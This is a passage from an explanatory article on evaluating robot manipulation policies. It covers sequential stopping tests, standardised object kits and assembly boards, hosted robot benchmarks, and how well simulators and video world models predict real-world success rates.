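The Toyota team ran 50 trials per policy even when one policy was far ahead after 15. A team can save time by stopping when the result is clear and adding trials only when it isn't, but with an ordinary test, both increase the risk of a false alarm. Suppose two policies are equally good, and an engineer plans 50 trials but tests at the 5% level after every ten, stopping at the first significant difference. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14%, because random variation could produce a significant difference at any of the five tests.

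A *sequential test* accounts in advance for repeated checks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed one called STEP for yes-or-no results. The evaluator first chooses the allowed false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, STEP declares the new policy better, declares the old one better or continues. This decision depends only on each policy's number of successes and the number of pairs so far, and is calculated in advance for every combination of these numbers. If the trials run out before STEP declares either policy better, it declares no winner.

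Deciding how much of the allowed 5% false-alarm rate to use at each stage is difficult. A rule that allows more false alarms early can detect large differences quickly, but it leaves less of the 5% for distinguishing similar policies later. STEP balances these aims while keeping the total false-alarm rate within the limit whenever the new policy is no better. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

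### N-SCORE by hand

STEP can't use partial scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test that works with any score between 0 and 1, including the rubric-based progress scores described earlier. It keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the rule is

new X = X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)].

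The number ξ, between 0 and 1, works like the share of their money that a gambler bets on the new policy. Here are four pairs with ξ held at 0.5:

| Pair | New policy | Old policy | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The test ends in favor of the new policy when the evidence reaches 1 divided by the allowed false-alarm rate, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. If the new policy always scores 0.5 higher than the old one, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.25. The evidence is 18.2 after 13 pairs and 22.7 after 14, so the test ends at the 14th pair.

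An evaluator can check the total after every pair because, if the new policy is no better, the gambler can't expect to make money, however long they play. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

The size of the bet affects how soon the test ends. With the same steady advantage, the test would end at the eighth pair with a bet of 1 and at the 62nd with a bet of 0.1. But with a bet of 1, a single pair in which the old policy scores 1 and the new one scores 0 would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. Uneven results also slow the test. With a bet of 0.5, a gain of 0.5 followed by a loss of 0.5 leaves 1.25 × 0.75, or 94% of the evidence, although the policies are level again. N-SCORE therefore adjusts the bet during the test, using only earlier pairs. The published procedure starts with a bet of 0, so the first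 pair doesn't change the evidence.

### What early stopping saves

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied both methods to the Toyota results, treating the trials as if they arrived one pair at a time. The table gives the total number of trials for five complex tasks on physical robots and five in simulation.

| Setting | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, progress scores |
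|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

N-SCORE with progress scores needed 43% fewer physical trials and 70% fewer simulated ones than the fixed design. The number of physical trials varied widely between tasks. N-SCORE needed 12 pairs for the breakfast table but used all 50 for the bicycle rotor without reaching a decision.

N-SCORE saves more trials than STEP mostly because it uses progress scores. An older betting method that used the same scores needed 260 physical trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE, though N-SCORE did better on several other datasets. The savings also depend on how many trials were originally planned. A laboratory that would have run only 15 trials per policy would save very few, and would more often end without a winner.

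The number of trials needed also fell sharply on RoboArena data. Tests based on success or failure needed about 80 trials to distinguish the policy π0-FAST from PG-Bin, the weakest policy. N-SCORE needed 18 using progress scores, even though comparing six pairs of policies raised the evidence threshold from 20 to 120.

This case favours progress scores, because the policies differed by more than 30 points in progress but only about 20 in success. However, the 18 trials show only that π0-FAST gets further on average, not that it finishes more often.

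Sequential tests still need independent pairs. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues also warn that two policies' scores may be related when both policies run from the same arrangement. They suggest keeping only one randomly chosen policy's score from each arrangement, which discards half the data when there are two policies. This correction may be necessary for STEP, which treats the two policies' results as independent. It seems unnecessary for N-SCORE, because the average difference between two scores equals the difference between their averages even when the scores are related.

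Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because a test is more likely to stop during a lucky run. Researchers who stop a test early shouldn't report an ordinary confidence interval. Abuelsamen recommends a *confidence sequence*, a wider kind of interval that remains valid whenever the trials stop. Finding out which policy is better may take 12 pairs of trials, but estimating a robot's success rate to within ten percentage points still takes about 100 trials.

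## Standard objects, task kits and shared robots

More trials make a laboratory surer of its own success rate, but they don't make that rate comparable with one from a laboratory that used a different mug. Organisers of shared tests therefore fix parts of the test in advance. Each part they fix rules out one explanation for a difference between two scores.

| What the laboratories share | Explanation it rules out |
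|---|---|
| Objects | One laboratory's mug had a bigger handle. |
| Layout | One laboratory put the mug closer to the arm. |
| Robot | One arm was more precise or had a better gripper. |
| Instructions | One laboratory told its robot exactly where on the shelf to put the mug. |
| Scoring | One scorer passed mugs that were lying on their sides. |
| Person running the trials | One evaluator turned the handle towards the gripper or stopped slow trials early. |

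The purpose of a comparison determines which conditions must stay the same. Someone comparing grippers must change only the gripper, while a factory choosing between complete systems needs only the task and the scoring to be the same.

### The YCB objects

The YCB set, named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, is an early attempt to give laboratories the same objects. Calli, Walsman and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research*, list 73 entries, including a mug, a power drill, tins of food, imitation fruit and a padlock with keys. They chose ordinary shop products over custom-made parts, which kept the cost to about $350, and wanted the whole set to fit in a large suitcase. They also published 3D scans so researchers could use the same objects in simulation.

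Standard objects bought from shops can be discontinued or redesigned. A 2009 list of 43 household objects for robot research came with a shopping list, but most of the objects were unavailable by 2015. A hand test for patients had a similar problem because it still called for a videotape. Calli and colleagues picked products that seemed likely to stay on sale unchanged, but a food company can redesign its cracker box at any time. A laboratory that buys a replacement would then get a box that looks different, which can affect a policy that recognises objects by camera.

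Two laboratories with the same pitcher and mug can still run different tests, so Calli and colleagues also proposed a template for protocols. It covers the task, the set-up, the robot and the information it has beforehand, the steps for the person running the trial, and any limits on how the robot may do the task. In their pouring protocol, the pitcher and mug start in ten specified arrangements, which other laboratories can reproduce to test their own robots. The robot loses points for liquid spilled or left in the pitcher. A robot called HERB succeeded from eight of the ten arrangements. In the other two, it grasped the pitcher but couldn't find a way to move it for pouring.

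Calli and colleagues warn that a protocol with too little detail isn't repeatable, while one with too much excludes laboratories with different equipment. For that reason, they didn't specify which robot to use. Teams also ran and scored the tests themselves, so readers had to trust that the teams had followed the protocol.

### Assembly boards

In assembly, an error of a fraction of a millimetre can stop a part from fitting, so the parts have to be much more uniform than mugs. NIST, the US standards institute, designed a series of assembly task boards, which are panels on which a robot fits small industrial parts. The first board includes pegs, gears and electrical connectors, among other parts.

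A board's designer must decide how tight the holes should be. According to *Peg in Hole Tasks*, part of the manual for a different assembly board, designs such as NIST's have large tolerances so that more kinds of robot can take part. This makes sense when many robots would otherwise score zero, but a test with loose holes can't distinguish good robots from excellent ones.

ManipulationNet, a testing network launched with NIST's support, uses a peg board with pegs of five shapes. Each shape has four holes, with clearances of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 mm (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, *ManipulationNet*, 2026). The board is clear acrylic, so a camera can show how far a peg has gone in, but the holes are harder for the robot to find.

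The first release includes four other tasks. In one, the robot threads a cable around clips along a given route. In another, it clears five YCB objects from a table, and the score includes the share of objects removed and the share of grasps that worked. A robot that removes four objects in eight grasps gets 80% for objects removed and 50% for grasps. In the remaining two, the robot rearranges a table by following written instructions and builds with coloured blocks from words or pictures. Both are physically easy by design, so that a failure probably means the robot misunderstood the request.

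### A ManipulationNet submission, step by step

ManipulationNet lets a laboratory take these tests on its own robot whenever it likes, while a central committee checks and scores the results. A submission works like this:

1. The team registers for a task and receives the kit, or prints the parts from published files. The protocol specifies the starting conditions, the goal and the success criteria.
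2. The team sets up its robot and adds a separate camera to record the trial.
3. When the team starts the client software, a central server immediately records that a trial has begun. Each team gets a limited number of trials in a given period.
4. The server sends a random one-time code, which the team shows to the camera. A video made earlier couldn't contain the code.
5. The server sends any instructions, such as a cable route or an arrangement of objects. The client reports each part of the task as finished or skipped.
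6. At random moments, the server requests a *hash* of a video frame. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single byte of the file changes the hash.
7. At the end, the client sends a hash of the whole video, then uploads the video. The upload can take days without giving the team a chance to edit anything, because the server already has the hashes.
8. Committee members check the one-time code, the hashes and the timing of the reported steps. They score the trial only if all of these match.

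These checks make it very hard to pass off an old or edited video as a new trial, but they can't show whether a policy or a person was controlling the robot. ManipulationNet allows both, and its home page, *Benchmarking Robotic Manipulation*, reports that the first submission came from a team that completed every task on a NIST board by teleoperating a multi-fingered hand. That is a sign that the tasks are possible with current hardware, but it is no evidence about autonomous robots. The baseline results that Chen, Kimble and colleagues published also provide little evidence about general policies, because they are preliminary and come from a separate specialised method for each task.

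Teams can also choose which results to submit. Chen, Kimble and colleagues intended the immediate registration and the limit on trials to stop teams from showing only their best performance. But according to ManipulationNet's client manual, a team that is unhappy with a trial should type "discard" before the upload. If a robot fills the whole peg board in 30% of attempts, a team that can make three attempts and discard the bad ones has a 66% chance of getting a perfect board to submit. The server records every trial that starts, so the organisers could publish the number of discarded trials next to each score.

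It is also somewhat unclear who does the scoring. Chen, Kimble and colleagues describe human judges, whereas NIST (2026) says AI gives a first score, which experts then check. Automatic judges did poorly on assembly videos in *FailBench*, so the human check matters most for pegs that stop just short of the bottom of the hole.

### Sharing the robots as well

Every ManipulationNet team brings its own robot, so the leaderboard compares complete systems. A higher score may come from a better policy, a better gripper or a more expensive arm. Researchers who want to compare policies alone have to run them on the same hardware.

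One way to give research groups a common robot setup is to publish a design that others can build. *DeepClaw* (2020), for example, combined a standard robot cell with common software for arms, hands and sensors. The other way is *central hosting*, in which an organiser keeps the robots, and teams connect their policies to them. Chen, Kimble and colleagues list several earlier centrally hosted projects, including the Real Robot Challenge and Train Offline Test Online.

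Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the design of the test station for their *RoboDojo* benchmark and also let teams use the station remotely. The benchmark has 18 physical tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots, such as stacking bowls, inserting a charger and hanging up mugs. Teams can train on 100 demonstrations of each task.

The policy can run on the team's own computer, which receives camera images over the internet and sends back movement commands. Before each trial, an evaluator uses an image overlay to restore the scene, as in the Toyota study. Each policy gets ten trials per task. Three people score each trial independently under a double-blind protocol. The organisers average the scores, publish the videos and accept appeals.

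A full test of 180 trials took 202 minutes with the policy π0.5, or 67 seconds per trial, including resets but apparently not scoring. That is fast enough for many teams to share one station. However, those trials used a computer on the same local network. Over a long internet connection, a delay of 0.2 seconds would equal five frames of the training data, so the delay might make a distant team's policy do worse. Running every policy on a computer beside the robot would remove this difference. The organisers could do this for the verified leaderboard, because teams must release their trained policies to appear on it.

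### What RoboDojo found

On the physical robots, π0.5 came first of ten policies in July 2026, with 23 successes in 180 trials (12.8%). InternVLA-A1 had 13, GalaxeaVLA had 8 and DM0 had none. Expert operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time, so the hardware was capable of the tasks.

Eleven of π0.5's 23 successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, and it never succeeded at seven others. Its overall success rate would be very different with another choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole test three times for three of the policies, and the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would be expected to produce at least that much variation, which suggests that the station didn't change much between rounds.

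RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks in five groups. "Generalisation" tasks change the objects and surroundings, and "memory" tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier, such as an object that has since left on a conveyor belt. "Long-horizon" tasks have many steps, "precision" tasks allow little error, and "open" tasks require familiar skills in ways the training data didn't cover. The table shows success rates for the two best policies and for people controlling the simulated robot.

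| Group | Tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Spatial Forcing | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | 8.0% | 10.6% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | 12.1% | 4.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | 8 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 79.8% |
| Average of the groups | 42 | 8.8% | 8.0% | 76.0% |

Hy-Embodied ranks first only because of the six memory tasks. Without them, Spatial Forcing would lead by 9.0% to 8.0%. The average also gives each group equal weight, so one memory task counts twice as much as one generalisation task. It isn't wrong to include memory tasks or to weight the groups equally, but a team whose robot doesn't need memory would do better with Spatial Forcing.

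PhAIL, the hosted picking test described earlier, runs each policy hundreds of times on one kind of job, so it can measure small differences between policies. RoboDojo covers far more activities but measures each one roughly. A policy that fails all ten attempts to insert a charger could still have a true success rate of 30%.

Hosting also limits who can take part, because each robot can run only one trial at a time. Open Robotics' *Competitions* page advertises the AI for Industry Challenge, an electronics-assembly contest that offers $180,000 in prizes and the chance to run a model on physical robots.

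### Control against breadth

The usual argument about standards goes as follows:

1. A gap between two scores is informative about the robots only if nothing else caused it.
2. Anything the laboratories leave open might have caused it.
3. Fixing things takes money and work, so organisers can do it for only a few tasks.
4. People want robots that can do much more than those few tasks.
5. Tight standards therefore give repeatable results on a narrow set of tasks, and loose standards give broad results that are hard to interpret.

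The argument is mostly right, but leaving something unspecified does less harm when it affects all the policies equally, as in RoboArena's pairwise comparisons. This helps with ranking the policies, but their success rates still depend on how hard the chosen scenes were.

Organisers can also add some variety by rearranging the same objects instead of buying new ones. The few clips on ManipulationNet's cable board, for example, can be arranged to create many different cable routes. But rearranging them doesn't test other skills, such as folding a shirt.

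Chen, Kimble and colleagues see a conflict between realism, open access and trustworthy results. In their view, object sets lack checks on the results, competitions exclude teams that can't travel, and simulations aren't realistic enough. Kits with verified video meet all three goals well, but they are less suited to covering a wide range of tasks. Each new task needs a new protocol and often new parts, and five tasks are a small sample of what people do with their hands.

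### A policy trained on one board

Teams can also train specifically for a fixed kit. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy in simulation on all 20 assembly tasks of NIST's first board. The policy received a reward only when a part came within 1 mm of its final position. Training started from many situations, including loose parts, parts already in the gripper and half-finished assemblies, and focused on those the policy solved about half the time. The policy reached a 98.2% success rate.

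This is an impressive result on parts as small as 4 mm, but the policy was trained on the same 20 parts it was tested on, so it might fail on a connector from another manufacturer. Someone who saw only "98.2% on the NIST board" could easily conclude that the robot is good at assembly in general, which the test didn't measure.

Defenders of fixed kits can reply that a factory usually assembles the same parts thousands of times, so it needs a robot that is good at exactly those parts. Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence that the policy did more than learn 20 separate skills. According to the *AlphaNIST* project page, 20 policies that were each trained on a single task averaged only 81.4%, so practice on one part seems to have helped with others. A stronger test would be to train on 15 of the parts and measure success on the remaining five.

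Organisers can make this kind of tuning less useful by keeping part of the test hidden. In NIST's *ICRA 2022 Grasping and Manipulation Competition*, teams could practise with the real parts, but the final board had them in different places. A robot that had memorised positions would fail, but one that had learned to handle only those parts could still succeed. RoboDojo tests submitted policies on both public and hidden layouts, but uses the public ones for its main ranking so that anyone can inspect and repeat the test. Ranking policies by the hidden layouts and publishing them afterwards would protect better against tuning, but organisers would have to prepare new layouts regularly.

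Changing the surroundings can matter even more than changing the layout, and it can affect which policy scores best. Half of the trials in RoboDojo's simulated generalisation tasks use the standard scene, and the other half have new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. Hy-Embodied had the best progress score in the standard scene, at 22.0 out of 100, but fell to 1.6 in the changed scenes, where it ranked seventh. Spatial Forcing fell from 21.3 to 7.0 in the changed scenes but ranked first there.

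### When two laboratories can't match a scene

Some scenes are difficult to copy even with identical objects. ManipulationNet's hardest clutter scenes contain stacked objects, which a person lines up with an outline in the camera image. A tin on the middle of a box and one near its edge may look almost the same from the camera's angle, but only the second will fall when the robot nudges the box.

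Such errors average out over many scenes if they are random, but not if a team knows its gripper's weaknesses and always places the tin slightly in its own favour, perhaps without noticing. Central hosting deals with this bias better, because the organiser's staff set up the scene for every policy.

A precise kit can also differ between laboratories. The boards for ManipulationNet's pegs have a manufacturing tolerance of 0.02 mm, which is as large as the clearance of the tightest holes, so two official boards could differ noticeably in difficulty for those holes. Temperature also slightly changes the fit, because the acrylic boards expand about four times as much as the stainless steel pegs. In a room 5°C warmer, the clearance around a 20 mm peg would grow by about 0.005 mm, a quarter of the intended 0.02 mm.

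None of this matters for the holes with 1 mm or 3 mm of clearance, and it matters little at 0.1 mm, so most of the board still allows a fair comparison. For the tightest holes, the organisers could measure each board before sending it out and publish the measurements with the team's score.

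## Simulation as a substitute for real trials

A simulator is a program that calculates, in small time steps, how a scene changes as a robot acts in it. Two laboratories can load the same simulated peg board from the same file, but they can't buy physical boards that match to a hundredth of a millimetre. Simulated trials are cheap and start from identical scenes, but they can usefully replace real trials only if robots that do well in simulation also do well on a real table.

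### What an evaluator gains

A simulator stores the exact position and speed of every object, so a program can score trials automatically. The success checks can still be wrong, as with the computer mouse that passed while hanging above its stand, but the program can also log events that the checks ignore. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It technically succeeded, but it also put an orange in the bin. NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, RoboLab, records wrong objects, drops and gripper collisions in every trial.

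Simulation also makes large numbers of trials practical. NVIDIA calculates that a 90% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9% over 70 trials and 88.0% to 91.8% over 1,030. RoboDojo's physical station needed 67 seconds per trial, so 1,030 trials of a single policy would take 19 hours there, whereas a simulator can run many copies of the scene at once. However, the narrower interval is for the success rate in the simulator, and running more simulated trials can't show how far that rate is from the real one.

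A score can also be misleading if the policy receives the exact state. Abuelsamen uses the term *privileged state* for information that a simulator can supply but a robot can't sense, such as an object's mass or the friction on its surface. Researchers often train a first policy with this information, then train a second policy to copy it using only camera images and joint readings. Only the second policy's score is relevant to a physical robot.

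### Contact, friction, cloth and images

Contact is the hardest part of the physics. A finger can push an object but can't pull it, and the equations of motion change whenever the finger touches the object or lets go. Even the idealised equations can fail. In Abuelsamen's example, a rod sliding on rough ground has some configurations with no consistent solution and others with more than one.

Simulators only approximate contact, so solid objects can sink into each other a little. BimanGrasp, a method for planning two-handed grasps, rejected a grasp only when the total overlap exceeded 1.5 mm. That tolerance is probably good enough for holding a bottle. But it is 75 times the clearance of the tightest holes on ManipulationNet's peg board, so a simulator with errors of that size couldn't show whether a peg fits.

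An engineer who simulates a gripper holding a mug has to choose a value for the friction between them, but the real value is hard to know because it changes as the gripper pads wear. If the chosen value is too high, a policy with a weak grip will look as good as one with a firm grip. Cloth, cables and liquids add another difficulty, because the simulator also has to calculate how their shape changes throughout the trial.

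Simulated camera images also differ from real ones. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that changes in lighting and camera position can cut a policy's success rate by 30% to 50%. A policy trained on real images may therefore fail in simulation because the simulated scene looks different.

Some simulators also pause while the policy chooses an action. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claude plays robotics* when language models controlled robots directly, because the models would otherwise have failed simply by reacting too slowly. Real-time control of the legged robots in the study would need about 83 decisions a second, and the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues present the results as an upper limit on what the models could do. The pause matters less for an arm fixed to a table, because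 the arm can't fall over while it waits.

### What counts as predicting a real score

A simulation can predict real performance by matching the real success rate, which matters to a factory that needs 95% reliability, or by ranking policies in the right order, which is enough for a researcher choosing between them. Yang and colleagues also propose comparing movements, since a robot might succeed equally often in simulation and in reality but in different ways.

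Researchers mostly report two measures of agreement. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points come to a straight line when each policy's real score R is plotted against its simulated score S:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Here R̄ and S̄ are the averages. The result is 1 for a perfect upward line and around 0 for unrelated scores.

*Mean maximum rank violation* is the measure of ordering errors from the RoboArena comparison. Here it takes the largest difference in real score between each policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences across policies.

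Here are four imaginary policies and two simulators.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 points | 12.5 points |

Simulator 2 reverses the order of the three good policies. Its estimates differ from the real success rates by 20 points for A, 10 for B, 20 for C and 0 for D, an average of 12.5. Its correlation is still higher than Simulator 1's, mostly because it gives D a very low score. A researcher who used Simulator 2 would choose C, whose real success rate is 20 points below the best policy's. Simulator 1 gets the order right, but a factory that relied on its 50% estimate for A would reject a robot that succeeds 80% of the time.

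Pearson correlation also stays the same if a simulator halves every success rate, so neither measure shows whether a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation will do so on a real robot. Evaluators have to compare the simulated and real rates directly to find out.

### From SIMPLER to RoboLab

SIMPLER, a 2024 project by Li and colleagues, was an influential early test of whether simulated scores predict real ones. The researchers built simulated copies of two physical robot set-ups, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated arm, and adjusted its controller until the same commands produced similar movements. Simulated and real results correlated strongly across a handful of policies. These included early and late training stages of the same model, which are easy to tell apart because a barely trained policy fails both in simulation and on the real robot.

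Copying a real scene can take up to about an hour with some later methods. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) builds new scenes instead. A person arranges objects from a library, or a language model proposes an arrangement and the simulator checks that nothing slides or falls more than about 2 cm. The benchmark tests each policy ten times on each of 120 table-top tasks. All the policies learned from recordings of physical robots, so they couldn't have memorised the simulator's scenes.

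The success rates were 28.0% for π0.5, 15.5% for π0-FAST, 7.2% for GR00T N1.6, 5.0% for π0 and 3.4% for a policy based on PaliGemma. All of these policies except GR00T also had ratings from RoboArena's physical comparisons. The two benchmarks ranked these four in the same order, which gives a *Spearman correlation* (the correlation between ranks) of 1.00. The Pearson correlation was 0.68.

Four policies are very few to base either figure on. Two unrelated rankings of four policies are identical one time in 24, and four pairs of unrelated scores have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.68 about one time in six. The gap between π0 and PaliGemma was also only about 19 successes in 1,200 trials, and a different selection of tasks could easily reverse it. The moderate Pearson correlation is less of a concern, because RoboArena's ratings are on the Elo scale and need not have a linear relationship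 with success rates. The result is encouraging, but a simulator that could only separate strong policies from weak ones could have produced it with a little luck.

RobotArena ∞ had even less evidence of this kind, with three policies on one task.

Yang and colleagues also changed one feature of the scene at a time, which is much harder to do with real lamps and cameras. The table shows success rates on two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

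| Change to the scene | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Very bright light | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Outside camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

All three policies did worse when the wrist camera was moved than when the outside camera was moved, so an engineer should probably check the wrist camera's mounting first. π0.5 was robust to lighting and π0-FAST mostly was, but π0 succeeded in 70% of trials in dim light and in none under very bright light. The paper's description of the models as robust to lighting therefore doesn't hold for π0.

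It isn't clear whether a physical robot running π0 would have the same problem or whether the policy reacts to something unnatural in the simulated light. RoboLab's comparison with RoboArena can't settle this, because it covers only overall scores. Ten physical trials in dim light and ten in bright light would probably be enough, since the difference in simulation is so large. Even when nobody trusts a simulator's success rates, it is useful for finding which physical tests are worth running.

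RoboLab's tasks mostly involve rigid objects on a table. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't properly cover cloth, cables and bags, or skills that need precise force or depend on complicated friction. Its agreement with RoboArena is therefore little evidence of whether a simulator can predict which robot will be best at folding shirts.

### Video models as simulators

A *world model* replaces the physics equations with a trained model that predicts what happens next. Many world models generate video. To evaluate a policy, the system starts from a photograph of a real scene. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the images the cameras would probably record as the robot moves, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movement. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

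The main advantage of a video model is that nobody has to build the scene or choose a friction value. A model trained on enough videos of towels may also predict how a towel folds better than equations would. But a generated video has no stored object positions, so the evaluator loses exact scoring, one of the best features of a physics simulator. A judge has to score the video instead, and the judge's mistakes add to the video model's. A small error in one image can also grow as the model generates later images from it, and an object may change shape or disappear. If most of the training videos show successful grasps, the model may generate a successful grasp when the real gripper would have missed.

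*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this approach by comparing trials generated by a video model with more than 1,600 physical ones. It used eight versions of the company's own robot policy on five two-armed tasks. The video model could predict which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Eight policies are better evidence than RoboLab's four, but these were all versions of one policy, and the video model might be less accurate for a policy that moves in ways the model's training videos don't show.

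### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Evaluators don't have to choose between trusting a simulator and ignoring it. They can run some scenes both ways and use the difference to correct the rest. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*, and the correction is the *rectifier*:

estimated real success rate = average of all simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired scenes

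Suppose a robot puts a mug on a shelf in 66% of 1,000 simulated trials. The evaluator recreates 40 of those scenes on a real table. The robot succeeds in 28 of the 40 in simulation (70%) and 22 on the table (55%). The rectifier is the difference, −15 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 51%.

The physical trials alone would have given an estimate of 55%. The correction lowers this because the 40 scenes were easier than average in the simulator, with a success rate of 70% compared with 66%, so they were probably a little easier in reality too. The large set of simulated trials partly corrects for chance in which scenes were chosen for the small set of real trials.

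The rectifier removes any constant error, so a simulator that is always 15 points too optimistic would do no harm. The precision of the estimate depends on how often the real and simulated results agree scene by scene. With n real trials, the variance of the ordinary estimate is the variance of one real result divided by n. With the rectifier and a very large number of simulated trials, it is the variance of the *difference* between the two results, divided by n. If the results usually agree, the difference is usually zero, so its variance is small.

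The table below shows how many real trials are needed with a simulator to match the precision of 100 real trials without one. It applies to a robot that succeeds half the time in both simulated and real trials. The last column is for a version of the method that gives the simulated results less weight when they agree less with the real ones.

| Scenes where the results differ | Real trials, simple rectifier | Real trials, best weighting |
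|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 40 | 36 |
| 25% | 100 | 75 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

When simulated and real results differ in half of the scenes, the simulated result carries no information about the real one. The simple rectifier then makes the estimate worse, because it adds the simulator's random variation to the robot's. The weighted version gives the simulator a weight of zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

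In practice the savings have been modest. SureSim, a 2025 method that applies this approach to robots, reduced the number of physical trials by about 20% to 25%. In the example above, saving a quarter of the physical trials requires simulated and real results to agree in 75% of scenes with the best weighting, or about 81% with the simple rectifier.

Much higher agreement may be impossible even with perfect physics, because a robot doesn't always get the same result from the same scene. If it succeeded in 90% of trials from half of the scenes and 10% of trials from the others, two physical trials from the same scene would have different outcomes 18% of the time, as would a physical trial and a trial in a perfect simulator. Averaging several simulated trials from each scene would help.

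Pairing the scenes also takes work. If building a simulated copy of a table takes an hour, the evaluator could have run more than 50 physical trials in that hour at RoboDojo's speed. The method is worth using when one copied table can be reused for many object arrangements or policies. Each policy still needs its own real trials, because too much friction in the simulator will raise the scores of a policy with a weak grip more than those of a policy with a firm one.

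### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Simulation is especially attractive for humanoid robots, which can fall over and break. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim in November 2026. Language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. There are ten tasks:

| Task | What the robot has to do | What counts as success |
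|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | Play a given melody | The last keys pressed match the melody |
| Chess | Play Black's checkmate in one move | The board shows the mating position and the hand is open |
| Abacus | Add a number to the one shown | The abacus shows the sum |
| Box to shelf | Carry a box from a table to a shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away |
| Dishwasher | Put a dish from the table in the rack | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
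| Laundry | Move the laundry from a chair to a washing machine | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | Fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings | The part is fully seated and the hand is open |
| Pour-over | Pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper | At least 150 ml goes through and at most 5% spills |
| Plants | Water every potted plant | Each pot gets at least 60 ml and at most 20% spills |
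| Navigation | Walk to a goal | The robot gets there without moving a package |

For each task, the model first gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene, and keeps only the files it writes, such as notes and code. It then gets ten scored episodes, each with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. It starts each scored episode with a fresh copy of those files, so it can't use anything it learned in one scored episode in the next.

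A success scores 100 and a failure can earn partial credit. The overall score is the average of the ten task scores.

| Model | Score | Successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is too large to be mostly luck, but the other two models are too close to rank. Astra's 39 failures averaged about 26 points, so its score is ten points higher than its success rate.

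Success also varied widely between tasks, which the overall rate does not show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model succeeded in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

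The piano task has one of the more generous criteria, because only the last keys count and a robot can play wrong notes and start again. Simulation is useful for the pouring tasks because measuring water spilled on a real floor would be tedious. If the 5% spill limit applies to all the water poured, a robot that gets exactly 150 ml through the dripper can spill about 8 ml and still succeed. The same movement might spill more from a real kettle, depending on how realistic the simulated water is.

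A perfect navigation score is strong evidence of balance only if the models had to write the walking controller themselves. In the July 2026 tests by Berman and colleagues, no model could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor, either by controlling the joints directly or by writing code to do it. Models controlled robots much better when they could give high-level commands to a pretrained controller.

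### The humanoid beside physical arms

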